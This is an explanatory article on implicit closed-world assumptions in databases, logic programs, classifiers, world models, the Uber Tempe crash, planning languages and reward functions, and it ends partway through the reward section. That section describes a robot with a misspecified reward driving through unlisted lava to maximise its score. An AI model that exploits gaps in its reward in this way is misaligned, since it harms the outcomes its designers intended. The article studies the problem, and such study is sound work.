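# Hidden closed-world assumptions in learned world models and agent specifications

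## The closed-world assumption in logic and databases

The closed-world assumption treats a statement as false if it is neither in a record nor derivable from it. For example, if an airline's timetable lists flights from Vancouver to Toulouse only on Mondays and Thursdays, the booking system will report that there is no Tuesday flight. No row of the timetable states this, so the answer depends on the closed-world assumption, which is not itself in the timetable. Under the open-world assumption, the system could report only that the timetable does not show whether there is a Tuesday flight.

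The closed-world rule works well for timetables because an airline publishes every flight it sells. AI systems apply the rule to lists that nobody has checked for completeness, such as the kinds of object a camera may see, the actions a robot may take, or the things that may go wrong on a job. Their designers rarely write the rule down, and the systems fail when they encounter something that isn't on the list. Database researchers worked out the logic of such lists in the 1970s, including a case where the rule fails.

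### Reiter's rule

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave the assumption its standard form. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, which came out in print in 1978, treated a database as a set of logical sentences, some of them plain facts and others general rules. The simplest sentence is a ground atom, a relation applied to named things with no variables, such as Connect(AC103, Vancouver, Toulouse). Reiter's rule runs through every ground atom A that one can build from the database's relations and names, and adds "not A" wherever the database (DB) does not entail A:

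closed(DB) = DB ∪ { ¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A }

The sign ⊬ means "does not prove". The system then answers questions from the enlarged set.

Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c, d), three students (A, B, C) and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. Teachers a and b teach student B. In ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, because no sentence in the database denies that c or d teaches B. To get the expected answer, c and d, one would have to add eight negative facts to the four positive ones. The closed-world rule supplies all eight. However, Reiter observed that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", and that a school unsure whether a teaches C could not use it.

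The closed-world assumption treats a fact as false only if the database does not entail it, and a database can entail facts it does not list. In another of Reiter's examples, a general rule states that the firm Foobar supplies all widgets. No row pairs Foobar with widget w1, but the rule implies that Foobar supplies w1, so the closed-world assumption does not treat this as false.

The closed-world rule can make a database inconsistent when the database contains an "or". Take a database whose only content is "A or B". It does not entail A, since B alone might be true, so the rule adds "not A". It does not entail B either, so the rule adds "not B". Together the three sentences form a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Such databases are easy to find. For example, a record might state that every employee is in one of two cities but give the city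 for only some of them. For each of the others, the rule adds that the employee is in neither city, which contradicts the record.

Reiter found that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when the closed-world rule is applied to it. In a Horn database, every sentence is a plain fact, a rule with a single conclusion ("if A and B, then C") or a prohibition ("not both A and B"). Timetables and stock lists usually have this form. A later, weaker version of the rule handles "A or B" by negating an atom only if it is false in every minimal model. A minimal model is a way of making the database true that makes no more atoms true than it must. For "A or B", one minimal model makes A true and another makes B true, so the weaker rule negates neither.

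### The open-world assumption

Under the open-world assumption, a gap in the record supports no conclusion. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small record about Marie Curie that lists her citizenship as Polish. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed reading gives "no", which happens to be right, and the open reading gives "unknown". But Curie also held Russian and French citizenship, which the record omits, so the closed reading wrongly gives "no" for France too.

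The closed-world assumption can do harm when it produces a false "no". *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) uses a table of foods and their allergens in which dark soy sauce has the single entry "soya". Under the closed-world assumption, the table implies that the sauce is gluten-free, but many brewers make soy sauce with wheat. Under the open-world assumption, nobody can call a food gluten-free until someone has explicitly recorded that it is. This is more cautious, but Razniewski and colleagues point out that a record holding only positive facts can then never support the answer "no".

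### Negation as failure

Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules, has used a practical form of the closed-world rule, called negation as failure, since 1975. To establish "not A", the system tries to prove A, and if the attempt fails, it counts "not A" as proved. *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* (Brass, 2017) gives the example of a library. The program records that one book is on loan and includes a rule that a book is available if it is not borrowed. Nothing in the program states that a second book, by Lloyd, is on the shelf. Prolog looks for a proof that someone has borrowed it, finds none, and reports the book as available.

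Clark (1978) showed in *Negation as Failure* that treating a statement as false when the attempt to prove it fails is sound if the program is read as a set of complete definitions, so that "this book is borrowed" becomes "this book, and no other, is borrowed". Clark called the result the completed database. The system's way of answering questions adds "and no other", which the programmer never wrote.

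Negation as failure and Reiter's rule can give different results. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, explain that no procedure can decide in general whether an atom has a proof, so a working system has to rely on a search that fails after finitely many steps. For example, a program with the single rule "p if p" does not entail p, so Reiter's rule gives "not p". But Prolog's search for p leads back to p and never ends, so it gives no answer.

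Variables cause worse trouble. Apt and Bol give a program that states that 0 is zero and that a thing is positive if it is not zero. Prolog answers "yes" when asked whether 1 is positive, but "no" when asked whether anything is positive, because it finds something that is zero and treats the negation as failed. Clark's remedy was to infer a negation from failure only for atoms without variables. Apt and Bol remark that most Prolog systems draw the wrong conclusion anyway.

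### Why a new fact can overturn an old conclusion

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. This property is usually called monotony (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001). Closed-world reasoning lacks it. Apt and Bol show this with the one-rule program "p if q". The program alone yields "not p", because nothing proves q. If the fact q is added, p follows and "not p" no longer does. Similarly, adding a Tuesday row to a flight table removes the conclusion that there is no Tuesday flight.

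Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of such reasoning. In the static use, the information is complete, and the closed-world rule only saves writing down every absent connection. In the dynamic use, people draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it if they learn otherwise. For example, people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then retract this when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. When a new row is added to a complete timetable, the airline has changed its schedule, and the system's earlier "no" was correct when given, whereas the conclusion that Tweety flies was wrong all along. The inference has the same form in both cases, and users can't tell from the output which case applies.

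### Facts, objects and vocabulary

The term "closed-world assumption" is used for several different assumptions, each of which treats a different kind of information in a system as complete. Reiter's rule treats the list of facts as complete, so any unlisted statement about listed things is assumed false.

A system can also treat its list of objects as complete. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) made this a separate assumption, domain closure, which says that the only individuals that exist are those in the database. He also added the assumption that different names stand for different individuals. Apt and Bol illustrate domain closure with a program that contains one fact, p(a), and no name except a. In the smallest model that one can build from the program's own names, p is true of everything. Similarly, if a personnel file lists only one employee,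 who has passed the safety course, the query "has every employee passed?" returns "yes". That answer may be wrong even if every entry in the file is true, because someone who started work yesterday may be missing from it.

The closure that matters most for AI systems is closure of the vocabulary, the assumption that no kinds of object, event or relation exist beyond those the system has terms for. The library program has a term for borrowed books but none for stolen ones, so it behaves as though theft did not exist and reports a stolen book as available. Reiter's rule does not cause this error, because it negates only atoms built from the database's own relations, and "stolen" is not one of them. A reviewer checking the closed database for false sentences about theft would therefore find none.

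A logic program can respond in several ways to a query that uses a term outside its language. According to *Interpolation in Equilibrium Logic and Answer Set Programming* (2010), the orthodox view is that such a query is false, even if neither the relation nor the name belongs to the program's language; the alternative is to return "unknown". Prolog systems can do better than either by raising an error. According to *Undefined Predicates*, a page of SICS's Prolog manual, an undefined relation raises an error by default, but a programmer can switch this off so that the query fails quietly. A defined relation with no entries does not raise an error. SICS justifies the distinction on the grounds that typing errors easily produce undefined names.

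That error message is about the best case available, and it depends on a person introducing the new word. A system can express a query about a missing fact, such as whether a book is on loan, but the library program has no term for a query about whether a book is stolen. The open-world assumption doesn't help here, since "unknown" is a status for sentences that the language can express. Even the ideal record against which Razniewski and colleagues measure completeness consists, in its simplest version, of the true statements expressible with a given set of relations. A record could be perfect by that standard and still have a missing category, a kind of object, event or action that occurs in use but has no place in the system's model or specification.

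### World models and agent specifications

Missing categories cause problems in two places. One is the world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle provides a very small example. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, discusses a representation by Saul Amarel that describes each state with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. From state 331, the action "one missionary and one cannibal row across" leads to state 220. The three numbers have 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, which a program can search almost instantly.

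McCarthy then imagines a solver who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. Nobody mentioned a bridge, but nobody excluded one. Rule out bridges and the solver suggests a helicopter; explain the intended solution and he objects that the boat may leak or lack oars. None of this contradicts the text of the puzzle. Yet none of the 32 states stands for "there is a bridge" or "the boat leaks", so the model cannot predict what follows from either. (A trained model closes its world too, though its data and output format draw the list instead of an author.)

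In circumscription, McCarthy's own proposal, a reasoner conjectures that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. To handle the boat, the language needs a new category, "something that prevents its use", which the reasoner assumes is empty unless there is evidence otherwise. The category covers leaks and missing oars even if nobody has thought of them yet. But somebody had to foresee that boats can fail, and the reasoner still assumes by default that this one has not. McCarthy accepted that circumscription, though a rule of inference in puzzles, is a rule of conjecture in life. He was also unimpressed by the suggestion of simply assigning the bridge a low probability. People usually settle on the normal interpretation before they have defined a set of possibilities in which a bridge could have a probability.

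A closed-world assumption can also be hidden in the agent specification, meaning everything that tells an agent what to pursue, what it may do and what situation it is in, including goals, rules, tool lists and context. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of how language models treat missing information, uses a short specification in which Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. A glossary defines five relations, and the agent can approve, deny or request information. The record contains nothing about approval, so the agent should request information if the prompt declares the world open and deny if it declares the world closed.

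Models often fail to make that switch even when the prompt states the rule. Belardinelli and colleagues used templates to build 192 scenarios in which the correct answer depends on how the prompt says to treat missing information. A model got credit for a scenario only if it answered correctly under every rule. Six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta scored between 18% and 99%. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a program that always treats missing information the same way answers 70% of all items correctly but gets no credit for any of these scenarios. One model got nearly all the scenarios right, so the failure is not inherent in language models. But the results suggest that a designer who leaves the rule unstated has little idea which one an agent will follow.

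Changing the rule does not change the glossary. If a security team has frozen all releases, none of the five relations can record the freeze. Asking questions does not reveal it either, because the test counts as correct only questions about the decision itself or an unmet condition of the rule, and both come from the glossary.

### What closure is good for

The closed-world assumption is still useful because it removes the need to store negative facts. An airline with 200 flights among 50 cities has 490,000 possible statements of the form "this flight goes from this city to that one", of which 200 are true. A closed-world database stores those 200 and treats the other 489,800 as false. Reiter showed that a system need not compute the negative facts either. It can split a query into simple parts, look up each part in the positive record and combine the results, so "who does not teach B?"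 becomes the list of teachers minus those who teach B. He also proved that a consistent closed-world system always gives definite answers, whereas an open-world system may report only that someone is in one city or the other.

In practice, we need to know where the closed-world assumption holds. One compromise, the local closed-world assumption, applies the closed-world rule only to the parts of a record that someone has declared complete. Razniewski and colleagues name some domains where this declaration is reasonable: a company's employees and orders, students who must formally enrol, and the membership of a professional sports league. In each of these, a procedure ties the fact to its entry in the record, as when a person has to enrol to become a student. Facts and objects are often registered this way, but new kinds of event can occur without being registered first, so the vocabulary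 is the hardest of the three to declare complete.

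## How classifiers and world models rule out what they were not given

In the river-crossing puzzle, each state is three numbers, so anyone can see what the model can represent. A trained system's list of possible objects, causes and events is spread across several components. A reviewer has to check all of them, because one component could allow for unknown possibilities that the next rules out. The output layer is a good place to start, since its list is short and easy to see.

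### The output layer

An image classifier for cats, dogs and horses first computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These K probabilities always add up to 1, so the formula divides everything among the listed classes and leaves nothing for a tractor. (Vision-language models, which match images to text labels, often do the same with whatever labels someone typed in.)

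Suppose the image does show a tractor, and the scores are -5 for cat, -9 for dog and -9 for horse. If a negative score means evidence against a class, these scores are evidence against all three. But multiplying every term by e⁹ gives e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for cat and 1 for each of the others, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6/56.6, or 96.5%. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 would give the same result, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out.

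Standard training evaluates a softmax network only on its final probabilities, so the network doesn't have to give familiar cats high scores in absolute terms. This is a reason not to read too much into the level of any single logit, although some of the detection scores discussed later do use the level. It also means that the problem starts in training, before anyone applies the formula to a tractor.

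A designer can instead give each class its own yes-or-no output, 1/(1 + exp(-z)). The same three scores then become 0.7%, 0.01% and 0.01%, and all of them can be low because they need not add up to 1. Another option is to add a class for "none of these". In the tractor example, a score of 0 would give this class 99.3% of the probability. But the network has to learn when to give the class a high score, and it can only learn this from a finite set of training images that someone has collected.

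Many unfamiliar inputs lead a classifier to spread its probability over several classes, but this does not happen reliably. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. Some of the clothing pictures produced very low entropy and some ordinary digits produced high entropy, even with a method meant to expose uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. Valdenegro-Toro wants models that can output the equivalent of "I don't know", and notes that most models in practical use cannot.

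### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model seems better placed, because it carries its uncertainty explicitly. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis H_i and updates it when evidence E arrives:

P(H_i | E) = P(E | H_i) P(H_i) / Σ_j P(E | H_j) P(H_j)

If the prior P(H_i) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero whatever the evidence, so the posterior is always zero. Leaving a hypothesis off the list has the same effect, even though few designers would explicitly assign zero to something they thought possible.

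Suppose a program that diagnoses pump faults has two hypotheses, a worn bearing and a blocked filter, with equal priors. Its sensors record a strange vibration that a worn bearing would produce one time in a million and a blocked filter one time in a hundred million. Both hypotheses explain the vibration badly, but a worn bearing makes it a hundred times more likely, so its posterior probability is 100/101, or about 99%. A second, independent reading with the same likelihoods raises this to 99.99%. If the real fault is something else, these readings make the program more certain of a wrong answer, because it can only shift probability between the two hypotheses it was given.

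The calculation is again a softmax, applied to the logarithm of each prior times its likelihood. This time the discarded denominator has a clear meaning, as it is the probability that the whole model assigned to the evidence, here about one in two million. Dividing by it removes the sign that something was off. An engineer could record the denominator and compare it with its values for ordinary readings from a healthy pump or a known fault. A small value alone isn't suspicious, since any exact sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million.

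A third hypothesis, "something else", is worth adding because it keeps the prior for unlisted causes above zero, but it tells the program very little about what to do next. It makes no predictions of its own, so somebody has to make up its likelihood, and the diagnosis depends on that number. With a prior of, say, 1%, its posterior is 95% if it would produce the vibration one time in a thousand, but 0.2% if it would do so one time in ten million. McCarthy had a similar worry about giving the unmentioned bridge a low probability.

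### A prediction module: the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in unusual detail what the software computed in the last six seconds before the crash.

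The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that label and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. The software gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as static, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, although the software might still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

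The table follows the labels and predictions that NTSB investigators took from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
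| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross from one side of the road to the other. It planned to steer around what it classified as a static object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it could no longer do so. It then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about hard braking for hazards that weren't there. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

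According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did have a label for unknown objects, which a reviewer of the output layer would ask for, but the label made little difference because the path predictor had no entry for an unknown object that moves. The predictor treated "motion unknown" as "not moving", much as the library program treated "no record of a loan" as "on the shelf".

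The car's sensors had also recorded a series of the woman's positions over several seconds. Software can extrapolate a path from such positions without knowing what the object is, but the car's software discarded them each time it changed the object's label. Going by the recorded speeds and distances, the car still had just enough room to stop when it was 2.5 seconds from impact, because it was about 46 metres away and needed about 42 to stop within the software's own braking limits.

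The path predictor had no category for jaywalkers, even though they were a familiar hazard to the cars' operators. Uber trained the operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves.

The missing category was one of several problems behind the crash. The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators were among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made crossing mid-block a possible goal for pedestrians, kept the tracking history when labels changed and removed the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with the newer software, which labelled the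 woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the new goal contributed.

### Learned rules

Uber's path predictor depended on goals its designers had assigned to each label. A system that learns its rules from experience might avoid such omissions, or it might treat whatever it has never observed as impossible. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on this because the system it describes writes down its rules and proves theorems from them.

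In their system, a language model plays an unfamiliar computer game whose rules and goal it has to work out. It writes each suspected rule as a short program. If a rule contradicts any recorded move, the system has to revise or withdraw it before playing on. It then merges overlapping rules and translates the result into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A rule can agree with every recorded move and still be too narrow. In one game, bumping into a wall uses up energy. The system's early rules applied this energy loss only on the two levels where it had happened to bump into a wall during play. These rules accepted only 67% to 70% of valid moves on screens the system had never seen. After the rules were merged, a single rule applied the loss to every bump on every level, and acceptance rose above 99%.

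Closure can also be useful in a learned rule if the rule is explicit. In another game, a click normally changes 38 cells, and one of the learned rules is that nothing else changes. Pan and colleagues altered the game so that each click changed 110 or 146 cells. The rules, which they had frozen beforehand, rejected all 4,031 altered moves. The violations showed up at once because the assumption was written down and the program kept checking it.

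The main experiment tested whether the system could prove that a level was impossible to win. In the game, a block has to reach an exit, each move or click uses up part of a budget, and picking up fuel restores ten units. The researchers built two levels and searched the game's own program exhaustively to find the smallest budgets that allowed a win, which were 19 and 36. They then set the budgets to 18 and 35, so neither level could be won. The system played each level in three separate runs, and all six runs produced a Lean proof that no sequence of legal moves wins within the budget. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two strong language models with ordinary coding tools, produced no such proof in twelve runs.

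One kind of proof uses a function V that assigns each game state w a lower limit on the cost still to come. Lean checks two conditions:

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′) for every legal move a that leads from w to w′

V(w) ≤ 0 if w is a winning state

Applying the first condition to each move in any winning sequence shows that the total cost is at least V at the starting state. If that value is 19, a budget of 18 is not enough. The closed-world assumption is in the words "every legal move", which cover only the moves in the learned model. If the game allows a move that the model lacks, Lean never checks the inequality for it, and a winning sequence that uses that move may have a total cost below the bound.

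This happened in two of the six runs. One proof gave the minimum budget for a win as 20 instead of 19, because the learned rules left out that a small block can collect fuel by growing over it. The other gave it as 47 instead of 36, because the system had seen a shot fail and blamed the shot's limited range, when the terrain had stopped it. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, since the conclusions followed from the rules. The verdicts on the two levels were also correct, because the budgets were too small. But the rules behind the second proof would also have ruled out a win on a budget of 40, which is enough.

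Pan and colleagues define the condition under which a proof about the model carries over to the game. A model is a "sufficient cover" of a task if it can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the real environment. If the game can be won, it has an optimal winning sequence, and a model that meets this condition can reproduce it, so the model can be won too. A Lean proof that such a model can't be won therefore shows that the game can't be won either. This condition is much weaker than requiring the model to contain every move in the game, because the model can safely omit moves that appear in no optimal winning sequence.

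Nobody can confirm the condition by looking at the model alone. Once Lean has proved that the model can't be won, the condition holds exactly when the game can't be won either, because a game with no winning sequences leaves the model nothing to reproduce. Testing the condition therefore takes outside information, which the researchers got from the game's program by generating all the moves possible within the budget. After some repairs and additions, five of the six proofs held for the real game. The sixth came from a run that had reported the correct cost of 19, but its model let the block collect fuel in places where the game did not and missed a refund elsewhere. The correct cost therefore didn't guarantee that the reasoning applied to the game. A model can also match every sampled move and still lose the game because it lacks one key rule.

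Outside information also fixed the two wrong bounds. The researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, without revealing the route, the cost or the faulty rule. Within four more attempts at each level, it found both mistakes and proved the correct bounds, although one came out as 37 because that run assigned a cost to a winning move that the game makes free. GPT-6 Astra received the same hint about its own two wrong bounds and corrected both, though without proofs, while Claude Opus 5.5 corrected neither of its two. A deployed agent rarely gets a hint like this. Before the hint, each faulty model fitted its record and supported a valid proof.

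Explicit proofs help a reviewer decide where to look. In a further test, Claude Opus 5.5 received an otherwise accurate model with one wrong rule deliberately added, a valid proof based on that model, and access to the game. Its task was to find a real move that the model predicted wrongly. On the easier level, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. With a list of the rules that the proof used, it succeeded in 29, and with the faulty rule named, in 30. On the harder level, the results were 1, 3 and 5 out of 21, in the same order, which suggests that knowing where to look helps little when the revealing move is hard to reach.

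Such a list can include only rules the model has. It would have helped with the fuel and the blocked shot, because in both cases the model had a rule that was too restrictive. It would have left out any game mechanism for which the model had no rule, because no proof would have depended on that mechanism.

### Neural world models

Most neural world models have no rules to inspect. A model that predicts video frames can in principle produce any image, so its output format excludes nothing, unlike a softmax over three animals. Its training determines what it leaves out, and researchers can discover this only by testing it on things it has not seen.

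In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated balls that moved, collided or fell, then gave them three frames of a new video and had them generate the rest. For a ball moving at constant speed, their large model trained on three million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Bigger models and more videos of the same kind reduced the error within the training range but not outside it.

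The mistakes followed a pattern that the researchers called "case-based" generalisation, in which the model imitates the most similar training example. A model trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse partway through the video. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball within a few frames. This model matched new objects to training examples more by colour than by shape, so the nearest example to a red square was a red ball.

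Scale helped with new combinations of familiar objects, but not with speeds or sizes outside the training data. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight objects, four at a time, and held back 10 of the 70 possible combinations from training. With more training data, the share of physically implausible videos for those 10 combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

These were small models by today's standards, but similar behaviour has turned up since. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks and tested it on 10 new ones. In one type of failure, the model receives a maze it has never seen and redraws it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from training. The error occurs before the model predicts anything, in the tokenizer, which compresses each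 frame into a code and turns codes back into pictures. Any plan based on that code will therefore be for the wrong maze.

The researchers measured how well the tokenizer could reproduce a frame, using a scale on which every 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error. It scored 38.3 on familiar tasks and 17.3 on new ones, so the squared error on new tasks was more than a hundred times larger. They then tried several repairs, and the differences between them are useful to a reviewer:

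- Rebalancing the existing training data, so that every task counted equally, improved predictions on familiar tasks. On new tasks the reproduction score stayed at about 17.
- Training only the prediction component on data from the new tasks, with the tokenizer left as it was, did little. The predicted videos were still much less accurate than simply repeating the last frame.
- Training both components on 50 recorded episodes per task raised the reproduction score on the new tasks to between about 35 and 37, depending on how the researchers had collected the episodes.

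Rebalancing the old data failed because none of it contained the new maze, and retraining the predictor failed because the tokenizer replaced the maze before the predictor received it.

Hansen and Wang also tested four tokenizers that other groups had trained on far more data. These reproduced the familiar and new tasks about equally well, so broad training can stop a tokenizer from redrawing a new scene as the nearest known one, at least for scenes like these. But a tokenizer that can draw a new object doesn't give the predictor information about how the object behaves. All of the tests used simulated tasks and a fairly small world model, so it is still unknown whether the findings hold for much larger models or for real robots.

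A model may also distort or erase unfamiliar things instead of replacing them with the nearest known case. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), objects that were rare in the training data are visible at the start of a predicted video, then warp, blur or disappear, even when the robot's actions are ordinary. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports a robot video model that recoloured a scene under extreme lighting, apparently to match its training data, and produced false details when the robot had an unfamiliar object attached to its gripper. A planner that relies on such predictions can miss an obstacle whether the model has erased it or replaced it.

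Neural world models can also make the opposite error and predict things that cannot happen. Hansen and Wang give the example of a ball in the video game Pong that jumps back into play after a point. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models learn regularities, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. These models therefore make the closed-world assumption only to a degree. They assign low probability to unfamiliar events and may still predict impossible ones, whereas a logical database excludes unlisted facts completely.

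*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates models that predict one step or simulate many from models that revise themselves when new evidence contradicts their predictions. Revision would allow a system to add a missing category after deployment, but only if the system detects the contradiction. In the maze, it might miss the contradiction if it passes both its prediction and the next real frame through the same tokenizer before comparing them, because both may come out with the old walls and therefore match.

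### Policies without an explicit model

Some agents have no component called a world model, only a learned policy that maps what has happened so far and the current goal directly to an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals still has a model of the world that a reviewer can check. The agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.

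In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a sticking door opens on some unknown share of pushes, and a questioner tells a robot either to press button A and then make 100 pushes of which at most k open the door, or to press button B and then make 100 pushes of which more than k do. A competent robot will start with the button that gives it the better chance, which is B when k is low and A when k is high. As the questioner raises k, the robot switches from B to A near the number of pushes that usually succeed. If it switches at about 70, the questioner has learned that the door opens on about 70% of pushes, without looking inside the robot.

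Real agents sometimes fail, so the reconstruction is approximate. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and P̂ the reconstructed one. If the agent handles goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then

|P̂ - P| ≤ √( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

The permitted error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals, but for rare events it can be larger than the probability itself. If an agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, and an event follows an action 2% of the time, the formula allows an error of 2.1 percentage points, so the reconstructed probability could be zero. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that there can be unlikely transitions which an imperfect agent does not have to learn. A very capable agent can therefore act as though an uncommon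 event never happens.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state, and a second theorem shows that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from those agents' choices. The original proof also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. For agents that act at random, the result requires δ to be below one half, and the reconstruction is less accurate.

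The remaining assumptions matter more for missing categories. The mathematics assumes a finite list of states and actions, and every goal given to the agent is defined using that list. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a robot that can break permanently. A reviewer who has the list could use such goals to find events that the agent wrongly treats as impossible. But if the list has no state for a locked door, no goal defined using the list will reveal that the state is missing.

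## How goals, instructions and tool lists close the world

An agent with a good model of its environment can still act as though something does not exist, because its designer left it out of the instructions. The omission may be in a list of facts, rewards, permissions or tools, or in a description of the situation. The software or the agent's training then determines what the agent assumes about whatever is missing.

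### Planning languages

Researchers created the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, in 1998 so that different planning programs could compete on the same problems. A PDDL specification lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, write out a typical action, "pick", for a household robot. The robot can pick up an object if its hand is empty and both it and the object are at the same location. Afterwards the robot holds the object, its hand is no longer empty and the object is no longer at that location. Suppose a tray and a glass are on a table:

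Before: (HandEmpty robot) (At robot table) (At tray table) (At glass table)

Action: (pick robot tray table)

After: (Holding robot tray) (At robot table) (At glass table)

Two rules fill in what these lines omit. The first line describes the starting state, where Reiter's rule makes every unlisted fact false, so there is no glass at the sink. In the third line, any fact the action's effects do not mention stays as it was. Planning researchers call this the STRIPS assumption, after an early planner. Because of it, the author does not have to write that picking up a tray leaves the lights on and the door shut.

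Now suppose the glass is standing on the tray. The author has no term for one object standing on another, so the planner's model lists both as at the table. When the robot lifts the tray, the glass stays on the table in the model, but the real glass goes up with the tray or falls off. If the goal is to get both to the sink, the planner will send the robot back for a glass that is no longer there.

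The preconditions are also a list. "Pick" has three, so the planner treats any object that meets all three as one the robot can lift, including a tray screwed to the table. McCarthy raised the same problem with his example of a leaking boat.

Some omissions are easy to notice. If a user asks for a chicken burger and the model contains no burger, the planner finds no plan and the robot does nothing. Xiao and colleagues are more worried about silent failures, in which the robot carries out a plan even though its model is wrong about an object or about what an action does. One of their examples of missing knowledge is how much time a press of a microwave's "+" button adds. (Their own robot proposes additions to its model and checks them as it works.)

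The original PDDL manual included an optional open-world setting, under which unlisted facts did not count as false. This setting would not have saved the glass, because it did not change the rule about effects and could not supply the missing term.

### Reward functions

A reward function scores outcomes, and the agent tries to get the highest total. In a common form, the designer gives each feature of the environment a weight, and a route's total is the sum of each weight times the number of times its feature occurs. A feature that the designer never considered gets a weight of zero, so the agent acts as if the designer were indifferent to it, although the designer had no opinion yet.

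*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives an example of the problem. A designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and writes a reward with only dirt and grass terrain in mind. When the robot encounters lava, which the reward does not cover, it drives straight through it.

Suppose, for example, that reaching the gold earns 20 points, a step on dirt loses 1 and a step on grass loses 2. Lava isn't listed, so a step on it loses nothing. A detour around the lava takes 8 steps on dirt and scores 12. A shortcut takes 2 steps on dirt and 3 on lava and scores 18. Because every listed terrain loses points, the robot will even take a longer route over lava if that means fewer steps on dirt or grass.

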